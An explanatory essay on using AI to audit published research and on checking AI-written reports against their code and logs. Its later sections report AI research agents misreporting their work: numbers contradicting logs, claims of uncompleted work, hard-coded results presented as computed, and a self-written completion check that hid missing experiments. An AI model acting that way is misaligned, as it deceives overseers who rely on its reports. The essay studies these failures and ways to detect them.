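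In the audit, 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction made the paper's claim look stronger than it should. This suggests bias, because innocent slips should split more evenly, but the grading rule may have produced much of the imbalance. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. A mistake that made the claim look too weak does not undermine it, so the agent could easily have graded it as minor or passed over it. The audit could test for this selection effect by recording every change in a headline number, in either direction, before anyone graded its severity.

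The audit also lacks a comparison group. Its 2,035 problems come to about 15 per paper, roughly a third of what Refine's models raised in randomly chosen papers from the top journals. The two systems counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that Saez and Zucman are more careful than their colleagues, but 15 is not obviously a bad score. Flags are common in economics generally. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices after an automated check of 4,452 replication packages. The auditor would have to run the same procedure on similar papers by other people to show that Saez and Zucman make unusually many errors.

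Even the basic figures have been hard to report correctly. The project says that 69% of papers have "at least one". EconoTimes reads this as at least one problem of any kind. In the list that Cowen quotes, the 69% comes directly after the 147 serious problems, so it more likely refers to those, which would be a worse finding for the papers' authors.

### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

A few weeks later, a post on X said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in highly cited astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. Casey Handmer's accompanying website listed 872. The post described an index of about 150,000 papers, an audit of 50,000 and deeper checks on thousands more.

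Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers at a research institute for AI and cosmology, examined those checks in *In defense of astrophysics*. The audit had screened 50,269 papers only for shallow problems, such as signs of paper mills (businesses that produce fake research), leftover chatbot text, copied passages, retractions and forgotten notes to self. That screening found very little wrong. All 872 "major errors" came from a detailed check of 659 papers, made up of the 200 most-cited and another 459 added later.

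The error rate depends heavily on which papers are counted. The 872 errors amount to fewer than two per hundred papers if divided by 50,000, but 1.3 per paper if divided by the 659 that Claude read closely. If the second rate were right, the typical famous astrophysics paper would contain a major error, which is a reason to doubt the audit before doubting the whole field.

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries about papers Torrey knew. The first of the 872 entries concerned a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity, the share of its matter in elements heavier than helium. Astronomers estimate metallicity from a galaxy's light using calibrations, and different calibrations give different answers. Claude objected that the paper's simulations only matched the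 observed change in the relation over time because the comparison mixed calibrations.

Torrey concluded that "simulations match observations" may be a generous description, but that the evidence supports it and it is not an error. Claude's replacement for the claim was not a complete sentence and was barely readable. It also put too much weight on one calibration, PP04, although astronomers generally avoid depending on a single calibration because each has known uncertainties. Torrey was not a partisan of the original paper and had co-authored one of the papers that the website cites against it.

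The false alarm had a real basis, since calibrations do disagree and a sceptical referee might ask about them. But Claude called a debatable choice an error without the specialist knowledge of what is normal in the field. Son and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in much older models, which overlooked a field's conventions and made mistakes like a student's.

Durrett's post also discusses the fourth entry, on a 2018 paper by Hopkins and colleagues about simulating exploding stars. The paper presents a method for dividing the momentum of an explosion among the surrounding parts of the simulation. Pushes in opposite directions have to cancel, or the explosion would send the whole system drifting off. Claude argued that the method gives each neighbouring part its own boost and so breaks the exact balance that the paper claims. This kind of accusation is much easier to settle than one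 about calibrations, because it can be checked by adding up the pushes to see whether they total zero, though setting up the right sum takes someone who understands the method.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are errors by the AI, that experts could recognise them quickly, and that the project has so far mainly taken up people's time. The examples only partly support the first claim. Torrey examined a few entries about familiar papers, not a random sample, so we don't know whether 20% or 90% of the list is wrong. Still, the first entry on this list of "major errors" is not an error, which is a poor sign.

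The time researchers would need to check the list is easier to estimate. If an expert needs half an hour per entry, checking all 872 would take 436 hours, or about eleven working weeks. Whoever runs the model can produce another list of that length with little effort, but the astronomers whose work is on it have to check it or leave the accusations unanswered.

### Why flags in mathematics are easier to trust

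In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real.

One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain functions incorrectly, and added that the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. A co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had independently pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other flags were counterexamples showing that a published theorem was false as stated.

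Five flags are a small sample. A model whose flags were right only 60% of the time would still get all five right about 8% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it passed. Still, the contrast with astrophysics is striking, and at least two differences between the audits could explain it. In the mathematics audit, the AI raised very few flags, and each was specific enough to check. A mathematician can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 when shown why, but the complaint about calibrations included nothing comparable to test.

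Readers can check some complaints about statistics just as quickly. Anyone can repeat the calculation showing that 25 trainees cannot give a margin of ±3 points, or that a classifier is less accurate than always predicting "stays". A complaint that the control group is unsuitable is harder to check, like the one about calibrations, because it depends on what else is known about the groups. An overseer could therefore ask a model to attach a recalculation or a concrete counterexample to each flag where possible, and have experts check the rest.

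A larger search in mathematics had the same advantage. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study for MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of preprints and looked for explicit counterexamples, which were then verified and classified by severity. Of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, 64% had a counterexample. In 28% of all the papers, it relied only on careless wording whose intended meaning was clear. Another 30% had an error that was simple to repair, and only 6% had a major error that required reworking a central claim. The error rate could therefore be reported as 64% or 6%, depending on whether every counterexample counts or only the major errors.

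For 137 papers from August and September 2026, the share with a major error fell to 1.5% (two papers). If the rate had stayed at 6%, there would have been only about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Tim Gehrunger, who worked on the study and wrote the post, thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Another possible reason is that more of the recent papers were partly written by AI, and models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments written by a model.

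If authors are correcting their mistakes, the papers have improved. But if AI-written errors are harder for models to detect, the papers may be no better than before, and a clean result gives an overseer less assurance than it used to.

Even under the happier explanation, running the same model again will show almost nothing once authors have removed every error it can find, whatever else is wrong with the paper. The same happens when an AI system checks its own report before releasing it, so the overseer then needs a different kind of check, or at least a different model.

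### What a sample of expert checks adds

The table compares five audits by the number of flags they raised and by who looked at them afterwards.

| Audit | Papers | Flags | Flags per paper | Check on the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human*, hand-checked part | 60 | 316 | 5.3 | People checked all; 83% were real |
| Refine | 100 | 4,158 | 42 | A human once-over for serious errors |
| Saez and Zucman | 138 | 2,035 | 15 | A third AI agent |
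| Astrophysics | 659 | 872 | 1.3 | One expert looked at a few |
| Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen | 5 | 0.1–0.2 | The mathematician checked all; all were real |

The audit with the most flags per paper raised more than 200 times as many as the audit with the fewest. This doesn't mean that economics papers are 200 times as faulty as mathematics papers, because the auditors used different models and instructions. Asking for smaller problems produces more flags, and one audit counted every awkward sentence about interpretation while another counted only mistakes in the mathematics.

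Checking a sample of flags by hand makes it possible to estimate how many of all the flags are real errors. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports figures from a late-2025 audit of AI papers. The audit matches the design of *To Err Is Human*. A checker based on GPT-5 flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 errors per paper. If 83% of the flags are right, as in the hand-checked sample, the average paper has about 3.9 real errors. Mathematical slips made up 54% of the total. About 31% of the papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had at least one error that could affect how readers interpret the results.

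The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Researchers may have become more careless, but the increase could also come from longer papers with more equations, or from a new style of writing that the checker misreads. Counting errors per page or per equation would help adjust for length, and hand-checking a sample from each year would show whether false flags explain the increase.

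The astrophysics list could be tested in the same way. Suppose experts checked 50 of the 872 entries, chosen at random, and judged 20 to be real errors. The best estimate of precision would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%, which implies roughly 240 to 470 real errors in the full list. At half an hour per entry, checking the sample would take 25 hours, compared with 436 for the whole list. Even this rough estimate would be far more informative than 872 unverified entries. Sampling each type of complaint separately would be better still, since the model may be reliable on arithmetic but very poor on calibrations.

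Expert review can also show that many supposed errors are not errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed answers that models had given on six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were the result of an ambiguous question, an incorrect official solution or a grading mistake, rather than a mistake in the model's physics. After the experts repaired or excluded the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47% to 79%. The two scores cover somewhat different sets of questions, so the repairs alone may not explain the whole rise. The models in this study were being checked rather than doing the checking, but an auditor who finds a mismatch in a report can also be the one who made the mistake.

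Checking a sample of the model's flags measures only precision. To estimate recall, experts also have to read some papers in full without seeing what the model flagged. If they find 30 real errors and the model flagged 12 of them, its estimated recall is 40%. That estimate will probably be too high, because the errors that experts find tend to be easier to spot than the ones they miss.

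## Recomputing statistics and comparing reports with earlier plans

Expert readers let many errors through long before AI wrote any papers. In the 2010s, researchers began repeating published studies and often failed to get the same results, which became known as the replication crisis. In the best-known case, described in Econlib's *Economics Finally Trustworthy*, a team led by Brian Nosek repeated 100 experiments from top psychology journals in 2015, and fewer than half gave statistically significant results. That year, two Federal Reserve economists tried to reproduce 67 economics papers from 13 respected journals. According to Social Science Space's *A New Front in the Replication Wars* (2015), they got the same result for a third of the papers on their own, and for about half with the original researchers' help.

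Some published numbers were wrong, for instance because somebody had copied them incorrectly, and others were right but badly chosen. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink, whose laboratory at Cornell became famous for findings such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until a significant effect appeared. This practice, called p-hacking, is a selection effect. Journals retracted 18 of the laboratory's papers, and Wansink resigned.

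A copying mistake often leaves two numbers that contradict each other, so a simple program can find it. P-hacking leaves no such contradiction, so finding it usually requires the data or a record of what the researchers had planned.

### Recalculating p-values

Suppose a psychology paper states that one group scored significantly higher than another, *t*(58) = 1.91, *p* < .05. Here *t* is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and 58 is the degrees of freedom, which for two groups is the number of participants minus two. These two numbers determine the p-value, which is 0.06, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

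The free program statcheck does this calculation for whole papers. According to Michèle Nuijten of Tilburg University, one of its developers, the program converts a paper to plain text and searches for results in the strict format that psychology journals require. It then recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom and compares it with the printed one. It labels a mismatch an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if only one of the two p-values is significant.

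Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers. Roughly half of the papers had at least one inconsistent p-value, and in about one in eight, the inconsistency may have changed a statistical conclusion. Most of the inconsistencies were small and looked like copying mistakes. Reviewers and editors had missed all of them, although anyone could have found them without seeing the data.

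The developers tested the program against inconsistencies that people had coded by hand. It recognised only about 60% of the reported statistics, because it skips any that depart from the standard format. It classified the ones it recognised with 96.2% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the settings.

A critical comment under Nuijten's article uses a 2017 analysis by Schmidt to show why that accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. In the sample it discusses, statcheck recognised 685 results, of which 34 were inconsistent. It caught 29 of these, missed five and wrongly flagged 19 correct results, giving a precision of 60% and a recall of 85%. If the results it could not read were inconsistent as often as those it could, its recall over all results was only about 52%. A reader who trusted every p-value would have been right about 95% of the time, almost as often as statcheck. The drop-out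 classifier's 94% accuracy was misleading for the same reason.

The comment's conclusion that statcheck is not good enough for research seems too harsh when an author or reviewer uses it as a first screen, because checking a flag by hand takes a minute or two. The objection is stronger against the thousands of automatic statcheck reports on PubPeer, where a false alarm publicly casts doubt on somebody's work.

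Statcheck also raises some false alarms when authors follow good practice. Suppose the report on job-training centres tested 20 subgroups and found *p* = 0.02 for women over 50. An honest author could apply the Bonferroni correction by multiplying the p-value by 20 and printing 0.40. Unless the author marks the correction in a format that statcheck recognises, the program recalculates 0.02 and flags a gross inconsistency, whereas it would flag nothing if the author hid the other 19 tests and printed 0.02.

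Economists mostly put their results in tables, which statcheck can't read. Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues built a program called DORIS to extract coefficients and standard errors from tables in 50 leading economics journals and look for reporting errors. Dividing a coefficient by its standard error gives the test statistic. If a table in the census paper listed an effect of 15 points with a standard error of 10, the ratio would be 1.5, below the 1.96 normally needed for significance. A language model should be able to read results in almost any layout and pass them to a program that does the arithmetic, which would remove statcheck's main limitation.

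### Means that cannot occur

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test, which needs only a mean and the number of answers used to calculate it. Suppose 25 trainees rate a course from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. It could be 3.48 (87 / 25) but not 3.47, because the ratings would then have to add up to 86.75.

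A mean that is impossible for the reported sample size doesn't prove misconduct. If six of the 25 trainees skipped the question, the other 19 could have given ratings that add up to 66, and 66 / 19 rounds to 3.47. The mean would be correct, and the report's only fault would be that it didn't mention the missing answers.

The test gets weaker as samples grow. With fewer than 100 answers, about *n* in every 100 two-decimal values are possible means, where *n* is the number of answers. A wrong mean picked at random would pass a quarter of the time with 25 answers and 80% of the time with 80. From 100 answers upwards, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect any errors. Averaging several questions also weakens the test. If each of the 25 trainees answers four questions, the overall mean can be any multiple of 0.01.

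Percentages work the same way. A centre with 25 trainees can place 68% or 72% of them, but not 70%.

Both tests can expose some invented confidence measures, such as a p-value that doesn't match its test statistic. Neither can test a bare "confidence: 93%", because there is no other number to check it against. They also can't detect a wrong baseline or a selection effect, because every figure may be calculated correctly.

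GRIM can wrongly flag a correctly shrunk rate. If a program took the small centre's shrunk rate of 54.4% for a raw percentage, it would call the rate impossible, because 13.6 of the centre's 25 trainees would have to have found work.

### Running the code again

Many economics journals require authors to publish a replication package with the data and code behind their paper. Schwartz and colleagues collected every available package since 2000 from the five highest-ranked general economics journals. Their workflow has a language model rerun the original calculations and compare the results with the published ones. Including appendices, it found discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 articles (78%).

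A discrepancy here is a mismatch between a published result and the rerun, which is very different from a false conclusion. A mismatched coefficient in an appendix counts as much toward the total of 3,460 as a main result that can't be reproduced, so the total doesn't show how many of the mismatches mattered. Most articles can also have a mismatch even when almost all of their numbers match. For example, if each article and its appendix contain 500 numbers, and each number has an independent 0.3% chance of not matching, 78% of articles would have at least one mismatch.

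Two other large reruns had much more reassuring results. Brodeur et al. (2026) found that 85% of 110 economics and political science articles were computationally reproducible, meaning the original data and code gave the published results. They warn that this may be an upper limit, because their sample favoured journals that enforce data sharing. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) used an AI workflow on 384 political science studies. Of the 251 with accessible packages, 237 (94%) were fully reproducible. The three projects covered different articles and applied different standards, and the 78% is probably high mainly because a single mismatch anywhere was enough to count. Schwartz and colleagues also haven't finished their work, especially on appendices, so their count may change.

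The results of their sensitivity test are more worrying. The workflow removed one unit at a time from the data of 1,908 articles and recalculated the results. In 963 of them, leaving out a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. In the training report, that could mean that coaching appears to raise employment by 4 points with all 20 centres, but to lower it by 1 point without the largest. Estimates close to zero easily change by large percentages, and an article counts even if the estimate is a minor one. The test therefore doesn't show that half of the articles are unreliable, but it gives an overseer information that even a perfect reader could not get from the text.

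#### Checking without the code

Automated reports often come without a replication package, so an overseer may have to rebuild the analysis from its description. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested how well two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do this for a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan. Its five conditions gave the agents increasing amounts of information, from a bare task description to the full data and code. With the original code, both agents matched about 100% of the published numbers exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched at most 1% and Codex at most 40%, and Codex's results varied widely between runs. A methods section was still enough for both agents to reproduce the study's main conclusions reliably.

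An overseer without the code should compare conclusions and the rough sizes of results, not exact decimals. Methods sections leave out many small decisions, such as how to treat missing answers, and each can change the last digits. Rejecting every report whose numbers didn't match exactly would exclude nearly all the sound ones.

Seeing the published answer can also bias the checker. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), giving agents the original paper as well as the replication materials made them slightly more successful, but it biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. Knowing the published figure presumably makes it easier for an agent to arrive at it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) guard against this in their reproductions of social-science papers by withholding each paper, its code and its results from the agents. A fixed program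 then compares the new tables with the published ones cell by cell, and a further step traces each difference to its cause.

#### When the rerun matches

A p-hacked result reproduces perfectly, because the package contains the analysis that was chosen for giving that result. An overseer can also run the other reasonable analyses, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that coding agents have made this trivial. A reader can ask an agent to replicate a paper's analysis and then add any variations. If coaching appears to help in only one version out of 50, the published result probably came from luck or deliberate selection.

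Thomas and colleagues object that such robustness tests do not adequately guard against p-hacking, because an author who picks the variations can choose ones that agree. The objection is weaker when the overseer picks them, though an overseer who wants to discredit a report could choose ones that disagree.

Testing a result on new data avoids the problem, because nobody could have searched those data for a pleasing result when the paper was written. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Muravyev, who used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period. This method works better for stock prices, which keep producing new data, than for a policy that took effect once.

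### Comparing the paper with its plan

The result *t*(58) = 1.91 might be significant after all. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, gives *p* = 0.03. Using it is legitimate if the researchers chose the test and the direction before they saw the data, but it is p-hacking if they switched to it after a two-sided test gave *p* = 0.06. The paper could be identical in both cases, so a reader can tell which happened only from a record of the earlier plan.

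Researchers create such a record by preregistering a study, which means filing their pre-analysis plan with a dated registry. To check a report against the plan, an overseer lists every planned outcome, subgroup, exclusion rule and test, looks for each in the report, and notes anything in the report that was not planned. If the training centres' plan named employment among all trainees as its only outcome, a headline about women over 50 was added later. If the plan listed 20 subgroups and the report mentions one, the overseer has direct evidence of selective reporting and knows how many tests to correct for.

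These audits are tedious, and few people do them. The COMPare project at Oxford's Bennett Institute checked by hand for outcome switching, in which a clinical trial reports different outcomes from the ones it registered, but the work was too laborious to do on a large scale (Bennett Institute, 2026). The institute has since been helping to extend RegCheck, an open-source tool that uses language models to compare registrations with papers, so that it can detect outcome switching automatically. *RegCheck* (2026), the paper presenting the tool, argues that improvised use of commercial chatbots is unlikely to give standardised, verifiable or confidential comparisons. Users can run RegCheck on their own computers, which helps keep unpublished manuscripts confidential. Its developers were still evaluating it in July 2026, so its recall and precision are not yet established. In economics, *The Utility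 of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines the same use of AI.

Finding a deviation from the plan is only a first step, because most studies have one. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers, of which only 15 had followed their plans completely. A tool that flagged every paper as deviating would have been right 84% of the time. Many deviations are harmless or even improve the study, such as dropping a survey question that participants misunderstood. An overseer should therefore check whether the report discloses the change and whether the main result depends on it. If the data are available, the overseer can check the second point by running the planned analysis and comparing its result with the published one.

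Some plans are too vague to constrain the analysis. A plan to "examine employment outcomes", for example, would allow a report to use full-time or part-time employment after three, six or twelve months. Scienceverse, the project behind the manuscript checker Papercheck, notes that preregistrations are not always good enough to expose opportunistic analysis. Papercheck retrieves the preregistration and shows it next to the relevant part of the manuscript, and the reviewer compares them.

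A report can also follow its plan and still be wrong, because the plan itself can contain bad statistics. A system could state in advance that it will shrink all centres towards the national average, or compare the 20 weakest with their own past results, and then do exactly that. A registry date shows when someone filed the plan, but not whether they had already looked at the data. This is a particular concern with AI agents, which can analyse a public dataset in minutes, before anyone files a plan.

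### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

The same difficulty arises when a language model supplies the data. Researchers use models to label thousands of texts, for example as positive or negative, and then run statistics on the labels. They can try one prompt after another until the labels give the result they want. Preregistration does little to prevent this, since they can test prompts before filing the plan. Anyone who reruns the published prompt on the same model may get the same result and mistake it for confirmation.

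Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers commit to using a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can have tried it. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then preregisters the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards.

They tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots and are presumed human, so a finding that AI wrote a substantial share of them would be false. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. Nobody had changed these people's diets, and they ate fewer calories on the second day about half the time.

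The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or, for the diaries, to pick the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model, 17 of the 23 successful hacks on the reviews failed, as did 32 of the 44 on the diaries. The team also followed their own protocol by preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on its predecessor failed on it.

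As a baseline, 44 of all 184 valid results in the diary task (24%) reached 53%. Among combinations that had just succeeded on one model, 12 of 44 (27%) succeeded on the next, so a successful hack carried over hardly more often than an arbitrary combination worked. This is encouraging for the protocol because it suggests that tuning a prompt on one model helps a researcher very little on the next. But the protocol only returns the false-positive rate to roughly its level before tuning, which was about one in four at this lenient threshold, well above the usual 5%.

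The 53% threshold, which Thomas and colleagues chose so they could detect small shifts, also makes hacking look easier than it is. They point out that with 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 184 did.

A researcher could still try to get around the protocol by preregistering whichever combination had produced the strongest effect so far, or had worked most often. At least 60% of these hacks still failed on the next model. When the team considered one company's models at a time, at least half failed, though some of these groups were very small. Real effects that the team built into the diary data held up about as well when the model changed as when the team measured them again with the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next model.

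The hacks in this experiment worked through prompts and settings, but the choice of model also affected the results. Given the same prompt and reviews in batches of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the human reviews as AI-written, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two days later, labelled none. A researcher who wanted to claim that AI was writing peer reviews in 2020 could have found support by choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6.

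Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found the same weakness in scores that economists use to measure how much AI could affect each occupation. Three leading models rated identical tasks with the same scoring guide, but their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. When the researchers used the scores to estimate county-level effects, the results ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model had done the rating. A paper that reported only the negative estimate would contain no arithmetical error, and its code would run without errors.

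A report's conclusion can depend on which model labelled its data, even if that model has a good test score. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on two reasoning benchmarks and found that even the top performers disagreed with one another on 16% to 38% of the questions. When they used the models to re-analyse published studies in education and political science, the results also differed depending on the model. If a report relies on labels from a single model, an overseer who has the texts can relabel them with two or three others and check whether the conclusion holds.

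## AI-written reports checked against their own code and logs

An AI agent that runs an analysis can leave a complete record of its code, result files and logs. These files may include runs the agent abandoned, whereas a replication package usually contains only the analysis its authors chose to publish. An overseer with access to the agent's files can look up where a number came from instead of judging whether it sounds right.

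### 135 papers on open problems

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, had proposed the research directions and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents had no time limit and received the original papers with their data and code, the scientists' conditions and a list of rules for honest conduct.

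OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each paper together with its code and logs, using a rubric of specific pass-or-fail questions. The integrity questions covered, for example, whether the reported numbers traced back to recorded outputs and whether the code did what the paper described. Other questions covered whether the submission was complete and whether it met the scientist's standard. The model graded every submission four times, and a submission passed a question only if it did so in at least three of the four gradings.

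No submission passed every check, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the record, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. Many had more than one of these problems. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

A report fails the integrity check if it fails even one of about 18 questions, so the problem can be fairly small. In one typical failure, an agent reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when its logs showed 320. In another, it claimed ten random seeds (repeats from different random starting points) but had run nine.

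Strict marking doesn't explain all of the failures, though. Six of the nine agents had no paper that passed, and they met only 54% to 67% of the integrity requirements. Newer models did better than their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, and Opus 5 on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which could have raised its score.

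Agents also checked their own work, often badly. Lee and colleagues read the histories of 64 submissions by hand, and in 58 they found an agent treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of method at two problem sizes, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a completion check based on the launch program's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. An overseer who saw "41/41" in the logs would also have been misled unless they compared it with the original plan.

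### Real numbers in the wrong place

Many of these failures look like invention, so in *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the agent's files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the 211 remaining numbers, 158 came from the result that the submission described, 47 came from a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not turn up in the files.

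So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place. The sample had a larger share of easily traced numbers than the papers did, and correcting for this lowers the share of misplaced numbers to 81%. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it or quote one from an earlier paper.

One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but its files show that the score belonged to the baseline. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was actually a standard deviation from a different run. In a third case, a reported average over three random seeds came from a single seed. Each of these numbers would look normal in a results table, and the first invalidates the comparison between the agent's method and the baseline.

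Misattributed numbers were also common. An estimated quarter to a third of the numbers in the sampled papers lacked proper support, based on the study's weighted figures. Two members of the research team labelled the numbers and agreed on 45 of the 48 that both examined. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, five changed, always towards "wrong source". The original labels therefore probably undercounted misattributed numbers slightly.

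### Why searching for the number fails

Suppose an agent analyses the job-training centres and finds that coaching raised employment by 1.2 percentage points in the national sample and by 6.4 points among women over 50. It then writes in its report, "In the national sample, the effect of coaching was 6.4 points." An overseer who searches the files for 6.4 will find it and may conclude the claim is correct.

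Searching the files for a reported value does not catch misattributed numbers, because they exist somewhere in the files. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used to evaluate the method, this search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one and 95% in the other.

When result files are long, a reported number can also match an unrelated entry by chance. If a report gives an accuracy of 0.625 and the files contain 5,000 unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has a one in 1,000 chance of rounding to 0.625. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. In one real paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the entry whose context fit best was a configuration setting. In another, a multiplier of 1.57 matched a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

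### Matching the context and testing decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. It uses no language model. For a number in running text, it takes the surrounding 160 characters, and for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then finds every matching value in the result files, leaving out the agent's own prose and code, and scores each match:

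score = shared words / (√(distinct words in both places together) × √(words around the claim)).

In the coaching example, suppose the text around the claim has 16 relevant words, including "coaching", "effect", "national" and "sample". The file's label for the 6.4 has four words: "coaching", "effect", "women" and "over50". Two of them are among the 16, so the two sets together contain 18 distinct words and the score is 2 / (√18 × √16) = 0.118. This is just below the threshold of 0.12, so the program does not certify the claim. If the label had been "coaching effect national sample", all four words would match and the score would be 4 / (√16 × √16) = 0.25.

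It's a narrow escape. If the word "women" also appeared near the claim, the wrong value would score 0.18 and clear the threshold.

The program then repeats the scoring with ten decoys, nearby values that the paper did not report. For 6.4, the decoys run from 5.4 to 7.4 in steps of 0.2. The program certifies the claim only if the reported value scores higher than every decoy. If the files contain a dense grid of coaching effects with similar labels, a decoy such as 6.2 may score just as well, which would make the match for 6.4 weak evidence.

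The two tests guard against different errors. Comparing the context raised the share of accepted numbers that were properly supported from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoy test did not raise that share further, but it reduced the share of certainly wrong values that the program accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%. An overseer could leave out the decoy test to certify more claims if mix-ups are the main concern, but should keep it if the concern is invented numbers.

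With both tests, the program certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those were correct (92%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling any numbers, so they could not have tuned the thresholds to the answers. The program would certify only about 23% of an ordinary mix of claims.

In the labelled sample, 80 of the 126 numbers that the program didn't certify were correct. An overseer who treated every uncertified number as an error would catch 46 of the 53 errors, a recall of 87%, but with a precision of only 37%. The program works better for deciding which numbers need no further checking.

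Certification also does not measure the quality of the analysis. The program could correctly trace an improvement that was only regression to the mean.

### A language model with the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. It accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers, compared with 49% for the program. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. All 19 were misattributed numbers, so the model missed 40% of the misattributions even though it had been given the likely sources.

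The percentage of acceptances that were correct does not reflect this difference. On the 129 results not used to tune any method, it was 89% for both the model and the program. But the model accepted 102 numbers and the program only 57, so the model let through 11 bad ones, compared with six for the program.

The model looks better than the program, however, at detecting errors. It rejected 34 of the 53 bad numbers and about eight good ones, for a recall of 64% and a precision of about 81%. An overseer with little time might prefer the model's short list of likely errors, but one who must not rely on a wrong number should prefer the program's stricter certificates.

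Using both works better still. When the program and the model both accepted a number, it was correct in 51 of 52 cases. The program could certify the numbers it can, and the model could rank the rest so that people check the most doubtful first. The model depended on the program to find candidate sources, so its results don't show how well it would search thousands of files alone.

### A second judge passes twice as many papers

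GPT-6 Astra gave all the integrity verdicts in *Into the Unknown*. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity, and Opus 5.5 passed 12. The two models disagreed on eight submissions, seven of which only Opus 5.5 passed.

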